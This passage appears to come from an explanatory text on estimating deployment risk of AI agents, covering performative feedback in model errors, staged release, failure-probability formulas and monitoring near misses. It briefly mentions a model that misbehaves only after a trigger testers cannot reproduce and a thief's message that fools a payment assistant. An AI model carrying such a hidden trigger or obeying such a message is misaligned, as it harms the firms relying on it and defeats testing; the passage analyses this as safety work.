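Errors from early trials can also carry over into later ones. In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) split the error after each round into the sampling error of the latest data and an error inherited from the previous model, which helped produce those data. In the earlier example of a model that forecasts a single number, feedback of 0.8 carries four-fifths of each round's error into the next. After many rounds, the variance is about 2.8 times the sampling variance of the latest data. A 95% interval based on that sampling variance alone would contain the stable forecast only about 76% of the time.

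Gao and colleagues found the same kind of overconfidence in simulations, including one in which a program that routes requests between language models helped produce its own training data. They can correct the intervals by making small deliberate changes to the deployed model and measuring how the data change. This requires the data to change smoothly as the model changes, an assumption that Farina and Perdomo's theory does not need.

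### Widening use in stages

Staged release means giving an agent to a few users first and adding more as its record grows. Under the assumptions of Hubinger's formula, the chance of going from *n* safe runs to a total of *N* without a failure is (*n* + 1)/(*N* + 1), however many stages there are. An agent with 1,000 safe runs therefore has about a 0.1% chance of reaching a million without a failure. Staging does not prevent the first failure if the agent stays the same.

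Releasing an assistant in stages can prevent most failures after the first. Suppose the assistant fails on average once in 1,000 runs. Releasing it for a million runs at once would lead to about 1,000 failures. If the developer instead releases it for 1,000 runs and then for 10,000, she can expect one failure in the first stage and ten in the second. By the end of the second stage, she will almost certainly have seen a failure and can stop the release.

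This works only if someone discovers failures in time. The finance manager may take two weeks to discover a fraudulent payment, and if use grows tenfold every week, a hundred times as many assistants will be running by then. Monitoring near misses could give earlier warning. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during use and using it to forecast how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk.

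A firm that can absorb one failure but not two gains more from small stages. With the same assumptions, the chance of at least two failures is

*m*(*m* − 1) / ((*m* + *n*)(*m* + *n* + 1))

After a million safe steps, the chance of at least two failures in the next thousand steps is about one in a million, compared with 0.1% for at least one. Over the next million steps, the chance of at least two is 25%. But copies that share weights can fail together. A thief who finds a message that fools the assistant can send it to every firm on the same morning, so the second failure may come minutes after the first.

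The main objection to learning from deployment is that some failures can't be undone, so learning from them comes too late. Hubinger observes that test steps differ from steps of use only because people can recover from a failure in testing. When a failure would be irreversible, a trial deployment already counts as use, and its steps belong to *m*. If the developer has 1,000 safe runs from a simulation and then tries 1,000 runs in a real firm, the formula gives a 50% chance of a failure during the trial. This estimate is cautious, but running a longer trial to measure the risk would also increase it.

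The dangerous situation may also occur only once. A firm perhaps merges with a competitor only once, and for a week its approval rules, bank accounts and staff all change together, a combination that no earlier stage includes. A model that misbehaves only after a trigger testers cannot produce would likewise pass every stage before the trigger appears. Other situations arise only when use is widespread. Thieves who ignore an assistant when ten firms use it may study it when ten thousand do.

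Staged release still works for harms that are small, reversible, quick to notice and frequent enough to appear while few people use the agent. These include the office assistant's clumsy emails and misread totals, and duplicate payments to a supplier who will return the money. Staged release does not work for a leaked customer database, because nobody can reverse the leak.

External limits can move some harms into the first group. If the bank refuses any payment above 500 euros from the assistant, one fraudulent invoice costs the firm at most 500 euros, and the firm can afford to learn from it. But the firm will eventually want the assistant to pay larger invoices, which have different approval rules and attract more determined thieves. Even if the assistant has made 100,000 safe payments by the time the firm raises the limit, none of them were above 500 euros, so *n* for those larger payments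 is still zero.
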